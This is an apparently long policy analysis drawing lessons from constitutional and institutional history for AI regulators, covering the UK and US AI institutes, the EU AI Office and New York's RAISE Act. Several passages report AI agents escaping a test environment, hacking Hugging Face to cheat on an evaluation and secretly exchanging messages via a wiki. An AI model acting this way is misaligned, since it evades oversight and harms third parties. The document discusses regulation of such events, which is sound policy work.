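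*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan US House plan that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. If Congress did nothing more, the states would then get their powers back, so companies that dislike state laws would have a reason to support a lasting federal one.

A scheduled review keeps the rule in place while people judge it. New Zealand is the usual example. According to *Ingredients Conducive to Successful (and Lasting) Electoral Reform* (Nagel, 2014), the country's 1993 law required parliament to review the new electoral system after two elections. It did not require another referendum, though accounts often get this wrong. A committee carried out the review in 2000–01. Its survey found strong public support for another referendum, but members from Labour and from three small parties that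 owed most of their seats to the new system refused to call one.

The 2011 referendum was held because the National Party had promised it in its election campaign, and 58 per cent voted to keep the new system. Voters polled in June 1997, after only one election under the new rules, had preferred the old system by 54 per cent to 30, so an early referendum would probably have ended the reform. The delay gave people time to adapt, but the reviewers, acting in their own interests, also denied them a vote that many wanted. In its 2012 follow-up review, the Electoral Commission recommended lowering the threshold for list seats from 5 to 4 per cent, but the government did not act on the recommendation.

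Even a review that changes nothing can help founders agree. Brazil's constitution-writers were split in 1988 over whether to have a presidential or a parliamentary government. They chose a presidency and promised a public vote on the question five years later, which made the choice easier for the losing side to accept. In 1993 voters kept the presidency. Ginsburg and Dixon suggest that familiarity may have helped the presidency, so a review may not give both sides an equal chance.

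### Bonn after Weimar

West Germany's founders could study how democracy had collapsed in their own country. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, a majority of the Reichstag could dismiss the chancellor without agreeing on a replacement. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so they could bring down any government, though they would never have formed one together. Chancellors came to depend on President Hindenburg, who appointed them and signed the emergency decrees they used to govern.

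West Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, introduced the constructive vote of no confidence. The Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of all its members. Parties that oppose the chancellor but cannot agree on a successor therefore cannot use it. The Bundestag has held two such votes. In 1972 Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and in 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt.

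Twelve people headed Weimar governments in the 14 years before Hitler, while the Federal Republic had nine chancellors in its first 75 years. The constructive vote of no confidence explains only part of this difference. Most Weimar cabinets fell because a coalition partner left or the president withdrew his support, and only a few because they lost a confidence vote. The founders of the Federal Republic also weakened the presidency and allowed the constitutional court to ban anti-democratic parties. An electoral threshold for small parties and two decades of rapid economic growth helped too. The constructive vote can also keep a chancellor in office who lacks the votes to pass laws.

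It also had the side effect that some chancellors lost confidence votes on purpose. Because Weimar presidents had dissolved parliament so often, the founders made early elections difficult. In practice, a chancellor who wants one must first lose a confidence vote. Brandt arranged to lose one in 1972, Kohl in 1982 and Gerhard Schröder in 2005. Kohl had a working majority, but most of its members abstained so that he would lose. The constitutional court accepted the manoeuvre in 1983 and again in 2005. Olaf Scholz also meant to lose the vote he called in December 2024, but his coalition had already collapsed. The staged votes did little harm, but politicians had found a legal way around a restriction that the founders added for good reasons.

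The Basic Law also makes some of its parts harder to change than others. Two thirds of both chambers can amend most of it, and they have done so more than 60 times, but no majority may abolish democracy, the protection of human dignity or the federal structure. An AI law could similarly make the regulator's independence harder to change than its test methods.

### Two AI institutes without a founding statute

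Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023, both without founding legislation. Rishi Sunak's government turned an existing taskforce into the British institute and kept it inside the science department. The US Commerce Department placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to carry out tasks from an executive order by President Joe Biden. Both institutes tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Creating the institutes without legislation was fast, but it left later governments free to change them by announcement.

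In 2025 the British and American governments changed the names and tasks of their AI safety institutes. In February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He directed it towards threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

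By late 2026 their positions had diverged. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but say that it still has no power to compel access and that its reliance on developers' goodwill threatens its way of working. Ministers use its work. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cited its tests when he told parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role gives the institute influence but also ties it more closely to the government of the day.

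The American body has changed its name a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The institute is a success if measured by lifespan, because it has outlasted the order behind it and both name changes. But it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

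Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee unanimously backed a bill in June 2026 to write the center into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on the number of technical experts.

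A statute passed in 2023 would probably not have stopped either government from changing its institute's emphasis. Presidents can work around even a name set by law, as Trump did in September 2025 when he told the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a second title. A basis in statute did not prevent the dismissal of inspectors general or stop the consumer bureau from requesting no money. An overly detailed statute could also have done harm by locking in the priorities and staffing of 2023, because the field has changed enormously since then.

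If the law had required the American center to publish its evaluations by a fixed date, with exceptions for dangerous details, a failure to publish would have been a visible breach that Congress and journalists could pursue. A deadline for appointing a director would have helped in the same way. Such clauses offer less protection in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually repeal them.

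The British institute would have gained more from new powers, because a minister's announcement cannot oblige a company to hand over a model. Kyle said in 2024 that he would make the voluntary testing agreements binding, but two years later the institute still depended on companies' goodwill. A statute for either body could set the rules on access, publication and appointments, and leave test methods, thresholds and staff numbers to regulations that an outside panel reviews every two years.

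## Getting the new body running

A statute can set out an AI institute's powers, but somebody still has to appoint its head, pay its staff and bring those powers into force. Designed institutions often fail at this stage, and if a body never starts work, we can't learn from it whether its rules were good. Cyprus, for example, never formed the army its 1960 constitution described.

### Tunisia's missing court

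Tunisia adopted a constitution in January 2014, three years after overthrowing a dictator. Mekki recalls in *Constitutional impasse in Tunisia* that admirers called it "the most beautiful constitution in the world". One of its main safeguards was a constitutional court. Under the text reproduced in Constitute Project's *Tunisia 2014* (2014), the president, parliament and a judicial council would each appoint four of the court's 12 judges to single nine-year terms. The court could strike down laws, settle disputes between the president and the head of government, and decide whether an emergency justified the president's use of special powers.

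The constitution required the court to exist within a year of the first parliamentary election. Democracy Reporting International's *Les effets de l’absence de la Cour constitutionnelle pendant la législature 2014-2019* (2019) puts the deadline at 25 October 2015. In December 2015, after the deadline, parliament passed the law organising the court. The judicial council, which had to appoint a third of the judges, did not hold its first elections until October 2016.

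The most damaging rule was in that law, not in the constitution. It required each of parliament's four candidates to win two thirds of the votes (145 of 217), so just over a third of members could block every candidate. Proportional elections had produced a fragmented parliament, and its parties could agree on only one judge. Eight more voting sessions failed to fill the other three seats. The president and the judicial council could not make their appointments until parliament had made its own, so the deadlock kept 11 of the 12 seats empty.

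Tunisia's designers had provided a weak fallback. Until the court opened, a provisional authority of six people would review bills before they became law. It could not review laws already in force, and the constitution barred all other courts from doing so. Ben Abda, in *The Provisional Instance of Tunisia*, finds that the authority's decisions gave few reasons and avoided political disputes, often to the government's benefit. In 2014 its members disagreed about whether soldiers and police officers should be able to vote, so they sent the bill to the president without a ruling. In early 2021 the president refused to swear in new ministers, and the authority said it had no power to settle the matter.

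The fallback may have prolonged the deadlock. Bills could still become law without a court, so parties that feared their rivals' nominees lost little by voting against them. Parliament also could not easily end the deadlock by amending the constitution, because every amendment first had to go to the court, which had not been formed.

The two-thirds rule was in an ordinary statute, so Parliament could still change it, and in spring 2021 it passed amendments to make electing judges easier. President Kais Saied refused to sign them, using the deadline that the drafters had set to force the court's creation as an argument against ever creating it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tunisian President Resists Parliament's Bid to Create Constitutional Court* quotes him as saying, "They have missed the deadlines".

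On 25 July 2021 Saied dismissed the head of government and suspended parliament, citing the constitution's emergency article. That article required parliament to stay in session throughout an emergency. After 30 days, the speaker or 30 members could ask the constitutional court whether the emergency still existed, and the court would have 15 days to answer. Human Rights Watch's *In Tunisia, President's Power Grab and an Absent Constitutional Court* (2021) explains that the court did not exist and parliament was suspended. Just before the 30 days were up, Saied extended the measures until further notice.

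A court might not have stopped Saied. Many Tunisians initially supported the suspension, soldiers were keeping members out of the parliament building, and Saied might have ignored a ruling. The parties could not agree on four judges in seven years, so they might have ended up in a crisis even with a court. But the case shows that an appointment rule can prevent a safeguard from working at all, and here it left opponents of the suspension without the one legal procedure designed for their situation.

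Removing the deadlock rule did not produce a court either. Saied's 2022 constitution fills nine seats with the country's most senior judges, so parliament does not vote on them. The president only has to issue the order appointing them. According to Verfassungsblog's *Tunisia's Missing Court* (2025), he had not done so three years later. The simpler procedure did not help because only the president could start it, and he gained from waiting.

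### Italy's late court and Kenya's commission

Italy's constitution took effect on 1 January 1948, but its constitutional court did not hold its first hearing until April 1956. Parliament took five years to pass the necessary laws and more than two years after that to elect the five judges it was responsible for choosing, who each needed a three-fifths majority. The governing Christian Democrats were in no hurry to create a court that could overrule them, and the jurist Piero Calamandrei accused the governing majority of obstruction. The parties ended the deadlock by dividing those five seats between government and opposition.

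The court was useful from its first judgment, in which it struck down part of a Fascist-era police law that required permission to hand out leaflets or put up posters. Before it opened, ordinary courts could review laws, but they treated many constitutional rights as goals for future legislation and left much of the old law in place. The delay therefore harmed people, including those punished under rules that the court later found unconstitutional.

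Tunisia still had no constitutional court when Saied suspended parliament, seven and a half years into its constitution. Italy had no court at that point either, and an observer in mid-1955 could easily have concluded that it would never open, yet it opened after eight years. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to whether a body will eventually work. Italy shows that a body can recover from a late start, but it was fortunate that no president tried to suspend parliament in those eight years, so its record doesn't show that such a long gap is safe.

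Kenya's constitution-writers expected politicians to delay, so their 2010 constitution listed the laws that parliament had to pass and set deadlines of one to five years. It also created a nine-member Commission for the Implementation of the Constitution to supervise the process. The commission checked draft laws, coordinated the officials writing them and reported on progress every three months. It could not pass laws itself, but anyone could go to court if parliament missed a deadline. If parliament still failed to act, the chief justice had to advise the president to dissolve it, and the president had to do so.

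Much of the programme went ahead. Kenya had a new supreme court within a year, and elected county governments in 2013. Parliament also rushed many bills through in the last days before the August 2011 deadline, so the timetable probably made some laws worse. We can't say how much of the progress was due to the commission, because the deadlines and strong public support for the constitution also favoured reform. About 1,000 people had died in violence after the 2007 election, and few politicians wanted to be seen resisting reform.

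The ultimate penalty, dissolving parliament, failed when Kenyans tried to use it. The constitution says that no more than two thirds of the members of an elected body may be of the same gender, but parliament repeatedly failed to pass a law to achieve this. In September 2020 Chief Justice David Maraga advised President Uhuru Kenyatta to dissolve parliament. A court suspended the advice, Kenyatta did not act on it, and members served out their terms. Dissolution was too drastic a remedy for one missing law, and the president did not want to use it. The commission responsible for following up unfinished work had closed almost five years before Maraga's advice, with the hardest part still to be done.

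### A start-up checklist

These three cases suggest what a founding law should settle before anyone votes on it, as do the earlier problems with appointing judges at the World Trade Organization and funding the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

1. **First appointments.** Name who appoints each member and by what date. Let different appointers act at the same time, and let the body open once it has enough members to decide cases. Eight of Tunisia's 12 judges could have reached the majority of seven that rulings required.
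2. **Defaults when appointments stall.** Let someone else fill the seat after a fixed period, without needing the consent of whoever caused the delay. An acting head should have the full powers of the post, because a weak substitute makes delay comfortable.
3. **Budget.** Provide money for at least the first two years in the founding law, or through a levy that starts automatically. Otherwise opponents who lost the vote on the body can win the vote on its budget.
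4. **Staff.** Start hiring before the duties begin, with permission to pay specialists more than the usual civil-service rate. Set a minimum number of technical staff for the opening date and publish the actual number.
5. **Information powers.** Bring these into force first. A regulator can learn from documents while it is still hiring testers, but it cannot test a model it has no right to see.
6. **The order of duties and enforcement.** Begin with registration and incident reports, then add inspections and finally fines, each on a fixed date. Companies then have time to prepare, and the regulator has time to learn what is normal.

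Someone outside the body should also report publicly on whether each step has happened, as Kenya's commission did, and should keep that job until the last step is complete.

The evidence for this list is uneven. Several clear failures support the items on appointments and defaults. The advice on sequence rests more on reasoning, since no study here compares regulators that phased in their powers with regulators that received them all at once. Following the list also can't create political will. A law that fails on several items probably never had much support, so correcting its text might not make it work.

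### The EU AI Act's first two years

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with a long timetable and several bodies to carry it out. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Member states coordinate their practice and advise the Commission through the AI Board. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and an Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications.

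This structure is now largely in place. Uuk reports that the Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and the Board held its tenth on 18 November. The weakest part was the national authorities, which member states had to name by August 2025. Many missed that deadline.

The rules themselves start in stages, and lawmakers have postponed some of them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

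| Part of the Act | Original start | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2028 |

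The amendments also added a ninth ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as starting in December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) describes the strong powers the Commission has had over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models or have others test them, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers. Before ordering measures, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, and it can then make these binding.

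The Office had far fewer people than its founders had planned. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (May 2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. By December it had about 85, of whom only 30 or so were working on the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wanted more than 200. The European Commission gives a total of more than 125 across six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it.

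Far fewer people can examine models. Days before the powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) then reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. A New York Times article that Uuk summarises reported that the safety unit had about 40 people in late September. These counts probably overlap, and none suggests a large team for supervising dozens of developers.

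Money and hiring rules explain part of the shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office's €46.5 million with Britain's initial £100 million for its AI institute, and reports that at least two people had moved from the Office to the institute. The institute was free of much of the usual civil-service bureaucracy, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government at salaries below those in the private sector. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reports that the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after set-up began. It has since appointed an adviser. Unlike the British institute, the Office can compel a company to hand over a model, but the EU created that power before the Office had many experts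 to use it.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The new powers came during a series of serious incidents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

The Office began by asking for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of the riskiest models received extra questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not already been talking to the Office informally. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

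In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. That month, the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall a model in an extreme case.

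Euronews reported in October that the Office was investigating both companies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked the companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. By early December it had announced no fine or restriction on a model.

Four months is too short a time to conclude that enforcement is weak. A regulator needs facts before it can defend a fine in court, so requesting information is the right first step on the checklist. The Act also has a gap because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Hugging Face breach may therefore fall outside it, and lawyers disagree about how far the rules reach. More staff would not settle that question, which needs a court ruling or an amendment.

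The more worrying weakness is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Uuk summarises an open letter urging EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. With about 40 people, the Office will probably be able to examine only a few models closely and will have to accept most other declarations without checking them.

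### Whether to wait until everyone is ready

Supporters of postponing the high-risk rules have a reasonable argument. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed in order to comply, and some countries had no authority in place to answer companies' questions. Under the original date, careful companies would have spent money guessing how to comply, and the authorities might have lost early court cases by enforcing unclear duties. Fears about Europe's competitiveness also played a part, although they are a better reason to lighten the rules than to delay them.

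The harms of delay are easier to overlook. Job applicants and borrowers go without the protections for at least another 16 months. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about sixfold in that time, so standards written for today's systems may be out of date when the duties begin. Companies that prepared on time paid for compliance that their slower rivals could postpone, and may be less willing to do so again. A government that has not named its authority also faces less pressure to name one.

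The case for delay is strongest when a specific item is missing and somebody is responsible for delivering it by a fixed date. It is weak when the regulator lacks staff, because a government could then keep its own law from taking effect by not hiring. Lawmakers could also have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards and let others, such as keeping records and reporting serious incidents, begin in August 2026.

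The Act handled general-purpose models better. Developers' duties began in August 2025 and penalties a year later, and Mätzler describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. But the Commission's formal power to demand documents also began only in August 2026. If it had begun a year earlier, the Office could have studied developers' safety procedures before the summer's incidents instead of asking about them afterwards.

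### New York's two offices

New York has divided the work of its RAISE Act between two state bodies. DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, registers large developers and receives incident reports. ASSET, a new unit under Attorney General Letitia James, will take violators to court, though DIGIT can itself penalize certain failures to disclose information or pay the state's charges. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that James announced ASSET a week later. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

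| Checklist item | EU AI Office | New York |
|---|---|---|
| First appointments | Senior technical posts filled late | ASSET's incoming head chosen before the law takes effect |
| If a post stays empty | The Commission remains responsible | Existing departments remain responsible |
| Budget | Public money, less than half of the British institute's at its start | Charges on large developers |
| Staff | About 40 in the safety unit | ASSET still hiring six weeks before the start |
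| Information | Documents, access to models and staff interviews | Registration and incident reports |
| Order of start | Duties a year before penalties | Registration opens early, then duties and penalties start together |

New York's plan has practical advantages. Both offices belong to departments that already have lawyers, budgets and experience with large companies, so a slow start in one need not stop the other. Charging developers for oversight makes the budget depend less on the legislature's yearly decisions, though officials still have to set and collect the charges. Companies may be more open with an office that mainly receives reports than with one that mainly sues, but DIGIT's power to impose penalties weakens that effect.

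New York has also given its offices an easier job. A small staff can check whether a company registered or reported an incident on time. Neither office's announced tasks include testing models, so New York needs fewer scientists than the EU, but it will find it harder to tell whether a company's account of its own safety is true. New York's fines are trivial for a leading developer, while the EU's could exceed $1 billion for a company with annual sales of $40 billion.

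Splitting the work between two offices creates a new risk that neither will act on a late or implausible report. DIGIT may notice the problem but leave it to the attorney general, while ASSET's lawyers may not know the report exists. Each office could later say the other was responsible. They could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before January, that ASSET will receive every incident report on the day it arrives and that one named person will decide within a fixed number of days whether to investigate.

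## Adjusting the forecast for AI and testing the design in advance

Government officials have long left problems for other offices to handle, so New York could have foreseen that risk from experience. AI regulators will also face problems with few precedents, and their designers need to know which findings about states still apply.

Even a familiar programme can give very different results in a new place. The economist Eva Vivalt compiled 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. The typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100 per cent (Wiblin and Harris 2018). For example, if a type of programme had raised test scores by 0.5 standard deviations on average, the next study had an even chance of finding an effect outside the range from 0 to 1.

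Reforms with the same name, such as "decentralisation", can also differ in substance. Pakistan's military planners kept parties out of the new local elections and left it unclear which level of government was responsible for what. Bolivia's elected leaders gave power to more than 300 municipalities, where they expected their own parties to win. Faguet reports that the number of registered Bolivian voters more than doubled, and that by 2008 even President Evo Morales, at the height of his power, could not reverse the reform. Pakistan closed its local governments in 2008. Someone who knew only that both countries had decentralised would have expected similar results.

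A finding is more likely to apply to AI governance if the people and incentives that produced it are also present there. The findings on appointments, dismissals and budgets should carry over well, because politicians control these for AI regulators as they do for courts. The finding that guaranteed places in government help democracies after civil wars probably won't, because those guarantees reassured leaders who still had weapons.

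### Why AI bodies could be harder to predict

Forecasts based on averages need many earlier cases. Researchers can draw on 46 European electoral reforms and 792 national constitutions, but very few regulators have enforceable powers over frontier AI developers, and the European Commission has held its full powers for only four months. There are too few cases to call any design choice robust for AI regulators in particular.

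AI also changes faster than law. Wallsten (2026) argues in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that capabilities are advancing faster than any institution can characterise them, let alone regulate them. This is a serious problem for rules that name a quantity or a technique, such as a compute threshold, but much less so for rules about who appoints the regulator's head. The speed of change strengthens the case for leaving technical details to regulations that are easy to change. It weakens the case for following Taagepera's advice to keep rules for at least three elections, because after a similar period an AI regulator would be supervising very different systems.

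The small number of AI companies makes results more variable. Suppose each company has an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. With 500 companies, the share that complies will almost always be between 76 and 84 per cent. With five, there is a 33 per cent chance that all comply and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do not, and one of those could have the most dangerous model. These companies also have the money to fight the rules. Wallsten cites a model by the economist Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough to act before a new industry becomes powerful enough to shape the rules. If Callander is right, waiting until everything is ready is riskier for AI than it was for Italy's constitutional court.

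Developers also know much more than regulators about their own models and plans. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure. A forecast of the company's conduct based on its published policy would have been wrong. This supports the finding by Bormann and colleagues that formal rules do little unless someone applies them, as well as the case for giving a regulator its information powers first.

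The outcomes that matter most are hard to measure. Suppose an industry averages four serious incidents a year, and a regulator is meant to reduce that to two. If incidents are independent, there is a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer in a year even if the regulator has no effect, and a 14 per cent chance of four or more even if it succeeds. Wallsten writes that people use "AI safety" for at least four different things, from aligning models to designing institutions, so two honest evaluators could judge the same regulator by different standards. Unclear standards do most harm to forecasts of distant effects, as in New Zealand, where nobody had said which effect of the new electoral system mattered most.

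Some AI rules will also have to govern AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026). Törnberg warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work for agents. Reputation may not restrain an agent, for example, because an operator can copy or replace it. The earlier findings about behavioural responses are therefore weaker evidence for rules that govern agents, because they all come from people.

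### Why they could be easier to predict

A constitution has to deal with everything a state does, while an AI regulator may have only a handful of duties. A narrow duty involves fewer steps between the rule and its intended result. If each behavioural response is independent and 80 per cent likely, a goal that needs two responses has a 64 per cent chance of success, compared with 41 per cent for a goal that needs four. But this helps only if the promised result is also narrow, such as developers reporting incidents within 72 hours. Making AI safer would take as many steps as anything the electoral reformers promised.

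The small number of companies also helps, because a designer can talk to all of them. Israel's reformers would have needed a national poll to find out how people would use a second ballot. The EU's first formal requests for information went to a little over 30 companies, and an official could interview the relevant staff at each in a month or two. The companies will answer strategically, so it would be wise to ask former employees and rivals too. Familiarity does not guarantee accuracy, though. Polish party leaders knew each other well and still backed the best electoral law for their party only about half the time.

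Companies also employ professionals to respond to rules. Many voters never learn how a new electoral system works, whereas a developer's lawyers will read an AI law before it takes effect. Companies are therefore likely to adapt faster than voters and to comply more often with the letter of the law. But their lawyers will also look for the legal interpretation that costs the company least. With India's reserved posts, local power brokers could obey a quota and still try to keep control, and that lesson applies more strongly to AI companies.

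The best reason for optimism is that AI regulators resemble other regulators more than they resemble constitutions. Governments have regulated factories, medicines and banks for generations, and American agencies have had to publish forecasts of their rules' effects.

### How regulators' forecasts turned out

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared cost estimates made before 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules took effect with later assessments. The estimate of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Much of the error came from misjudging how much pollution the rules would remove. When a rule removed less than the agency expected, it cost less but probably also did less good. For rules by the two main American agencies, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too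 high.

Several habits push estimates of compliance costs upwards. Agencies overlook future inventions that make compliance cheaper, and they sometimes publish the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. Companies complain about estimates that are too low but have little reason to correct ones that are too high. Companies' own estimates can be much further off. Before the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, some in industry predicted costs of up to $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 permits sold for about $150. AI developers have the same incentives, so a designer should be sceptical of high cost estimates from them. However, the 25 rules that researchers studied are a small and unrepresentative sample.

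Forecasts of benefits were no more reliable. Resources for the Future, a Washington research organisation, reviewed 22 regulations or requirements. According to the Cato Institute's summary of those reviews, regulators overestimated the benefits by at least 25 per cent in ten cases, underestimated them in six and were roughly right in the other six.

The most useful evidence for a designer is about how regulated companies behave. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major rules by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For ten of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. For example, the agency expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6 per cent. Some paper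 mills avoided buying pollution equipment by making less bleached paper. In eight cases the agency also misjudged what would have happened without the rule, and in six it paid too little attention to new technology.

The EPA had decades of experience and, for power stations, detailed data on individual boilers. An AI regulator will know its industry less well at first. If its plan depends on developers complying in one particular way, the designer should probably assume a less than 50% chance of their doing so.

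### How well experts predict

Over the past decade, researchers have begun to collect experts' forecasts before running experiments, which lets them measure how accurate the experts are. The largest collection is the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned studies and people forecast the results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite a good guide to the actual effect.

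*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) is more pessimistic. In its five studies, 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often worse.

These results are compatible because experts can rank policies correctly while overestimating all their effects. Suppose three policies raise some outcome by 1, 2 and 3 points, and experts predict 6, 8 and 10. The ranking is perfect, but a forecast of zero would have been closer for every policy. Experts may therefore be more useful for choosing between designs than for estimating how much good one will do. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for this optimism. For instance, if past forecasts were typically twice the true effect, a prediction of 10 points should become 5.

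Averaging many forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economist Nicholas Otis used 9,295 forecasts by 863 academics of the results of policy experiments in four countries. When shown two policies, 65 per cent of individual experts could identify the one with the larger effect, while the average forecast of a random group of 30 experts did so 86 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the strongest version of Hayek's objection, that experts cannot foresee even near effects, looks wrong for simple interventions.

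It is harder to say which experts to ask. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, that expertise in the field made no difference, and that confident forecasters were less accurate than hesitant ones. Practical experience seems to help. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied 126 trials by two American "nudge units", government teams that test small changes such as a reworded letter. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but the paper found that people who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated.

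Most of these experiments concern a single step, such as whether someone who receives a letter books a vaccination. A trial in Sierra Leone is closer to institutional design. From 2005 the government and the World Bank gave 118 villages about $5,000 each and six months of help setting up a committee that had to include women and young men. Another 118 villages received nothing. The programme was meant to improve local infrastructure and make village decisions more inclusive. In *Long Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2021) asked 126 experts to predict the results 11 years after the programme started.

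| What the experts predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on infrastructure and the local economy | 0.22 standard deviations | 0.20 |
| Effect on local institutions, according to policymakers in Sierra Leone | About 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Share of villages entering a competition for a $2,500 grant | 42 per cent | 98 per cent |

The experts did best on the effect most directly tied to the money, though individual forecasts ranged from zero to 0.5. The policymakers who knew the country best were far too optimistic about its institutions, while 11 of the 23 academics predicted no institutional effect, which was slightly too pessimistic. Everyone's forecasts for the grant competition were much too low. One expert had thought $2,500 was too little for villages to bother with. Forecasts are therefore usually, but not always, too optimistic, and Casey and her co-authors admit that they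 cannot tell in advance which kinds of effect experts will predict well.

Experts can get even the direction of a response wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a review of 104 forecasting papers, describes an experiment with "lost" wallets. Economists predicted that 69 per cent of people would return an empty wallet and 66 per cent would return one containing $94. The actual figures were 39 and 66 per cent, so people were much more likely to return the wallet with money in it.

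The effects of an AI institution are harder to forecast than the results of an experiment with letters or wallets, because the institution acts through several steps, its opponents can adapt, and the results take years. These accuracy figures are best read as an upper limit on how well experts could forecast the effects of a new regulator.

### Trying the design out

Designers learn more from a trial than from a forecast. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that markets could to some extent predict which classic psychology findings would hold up, but that repeating the experiments was much more informative. Nobody can run a national AI regulator twice, but designers can test parts of one. The table uses a duty to report incidents as an example.

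| Method | Question it could answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Do reports arrive on time, and can staff use them? | Volunteers behave better than the companies a law would force |
| Exercise with real participants | Does everyone know who must act on a report? | Nothing is at stake |
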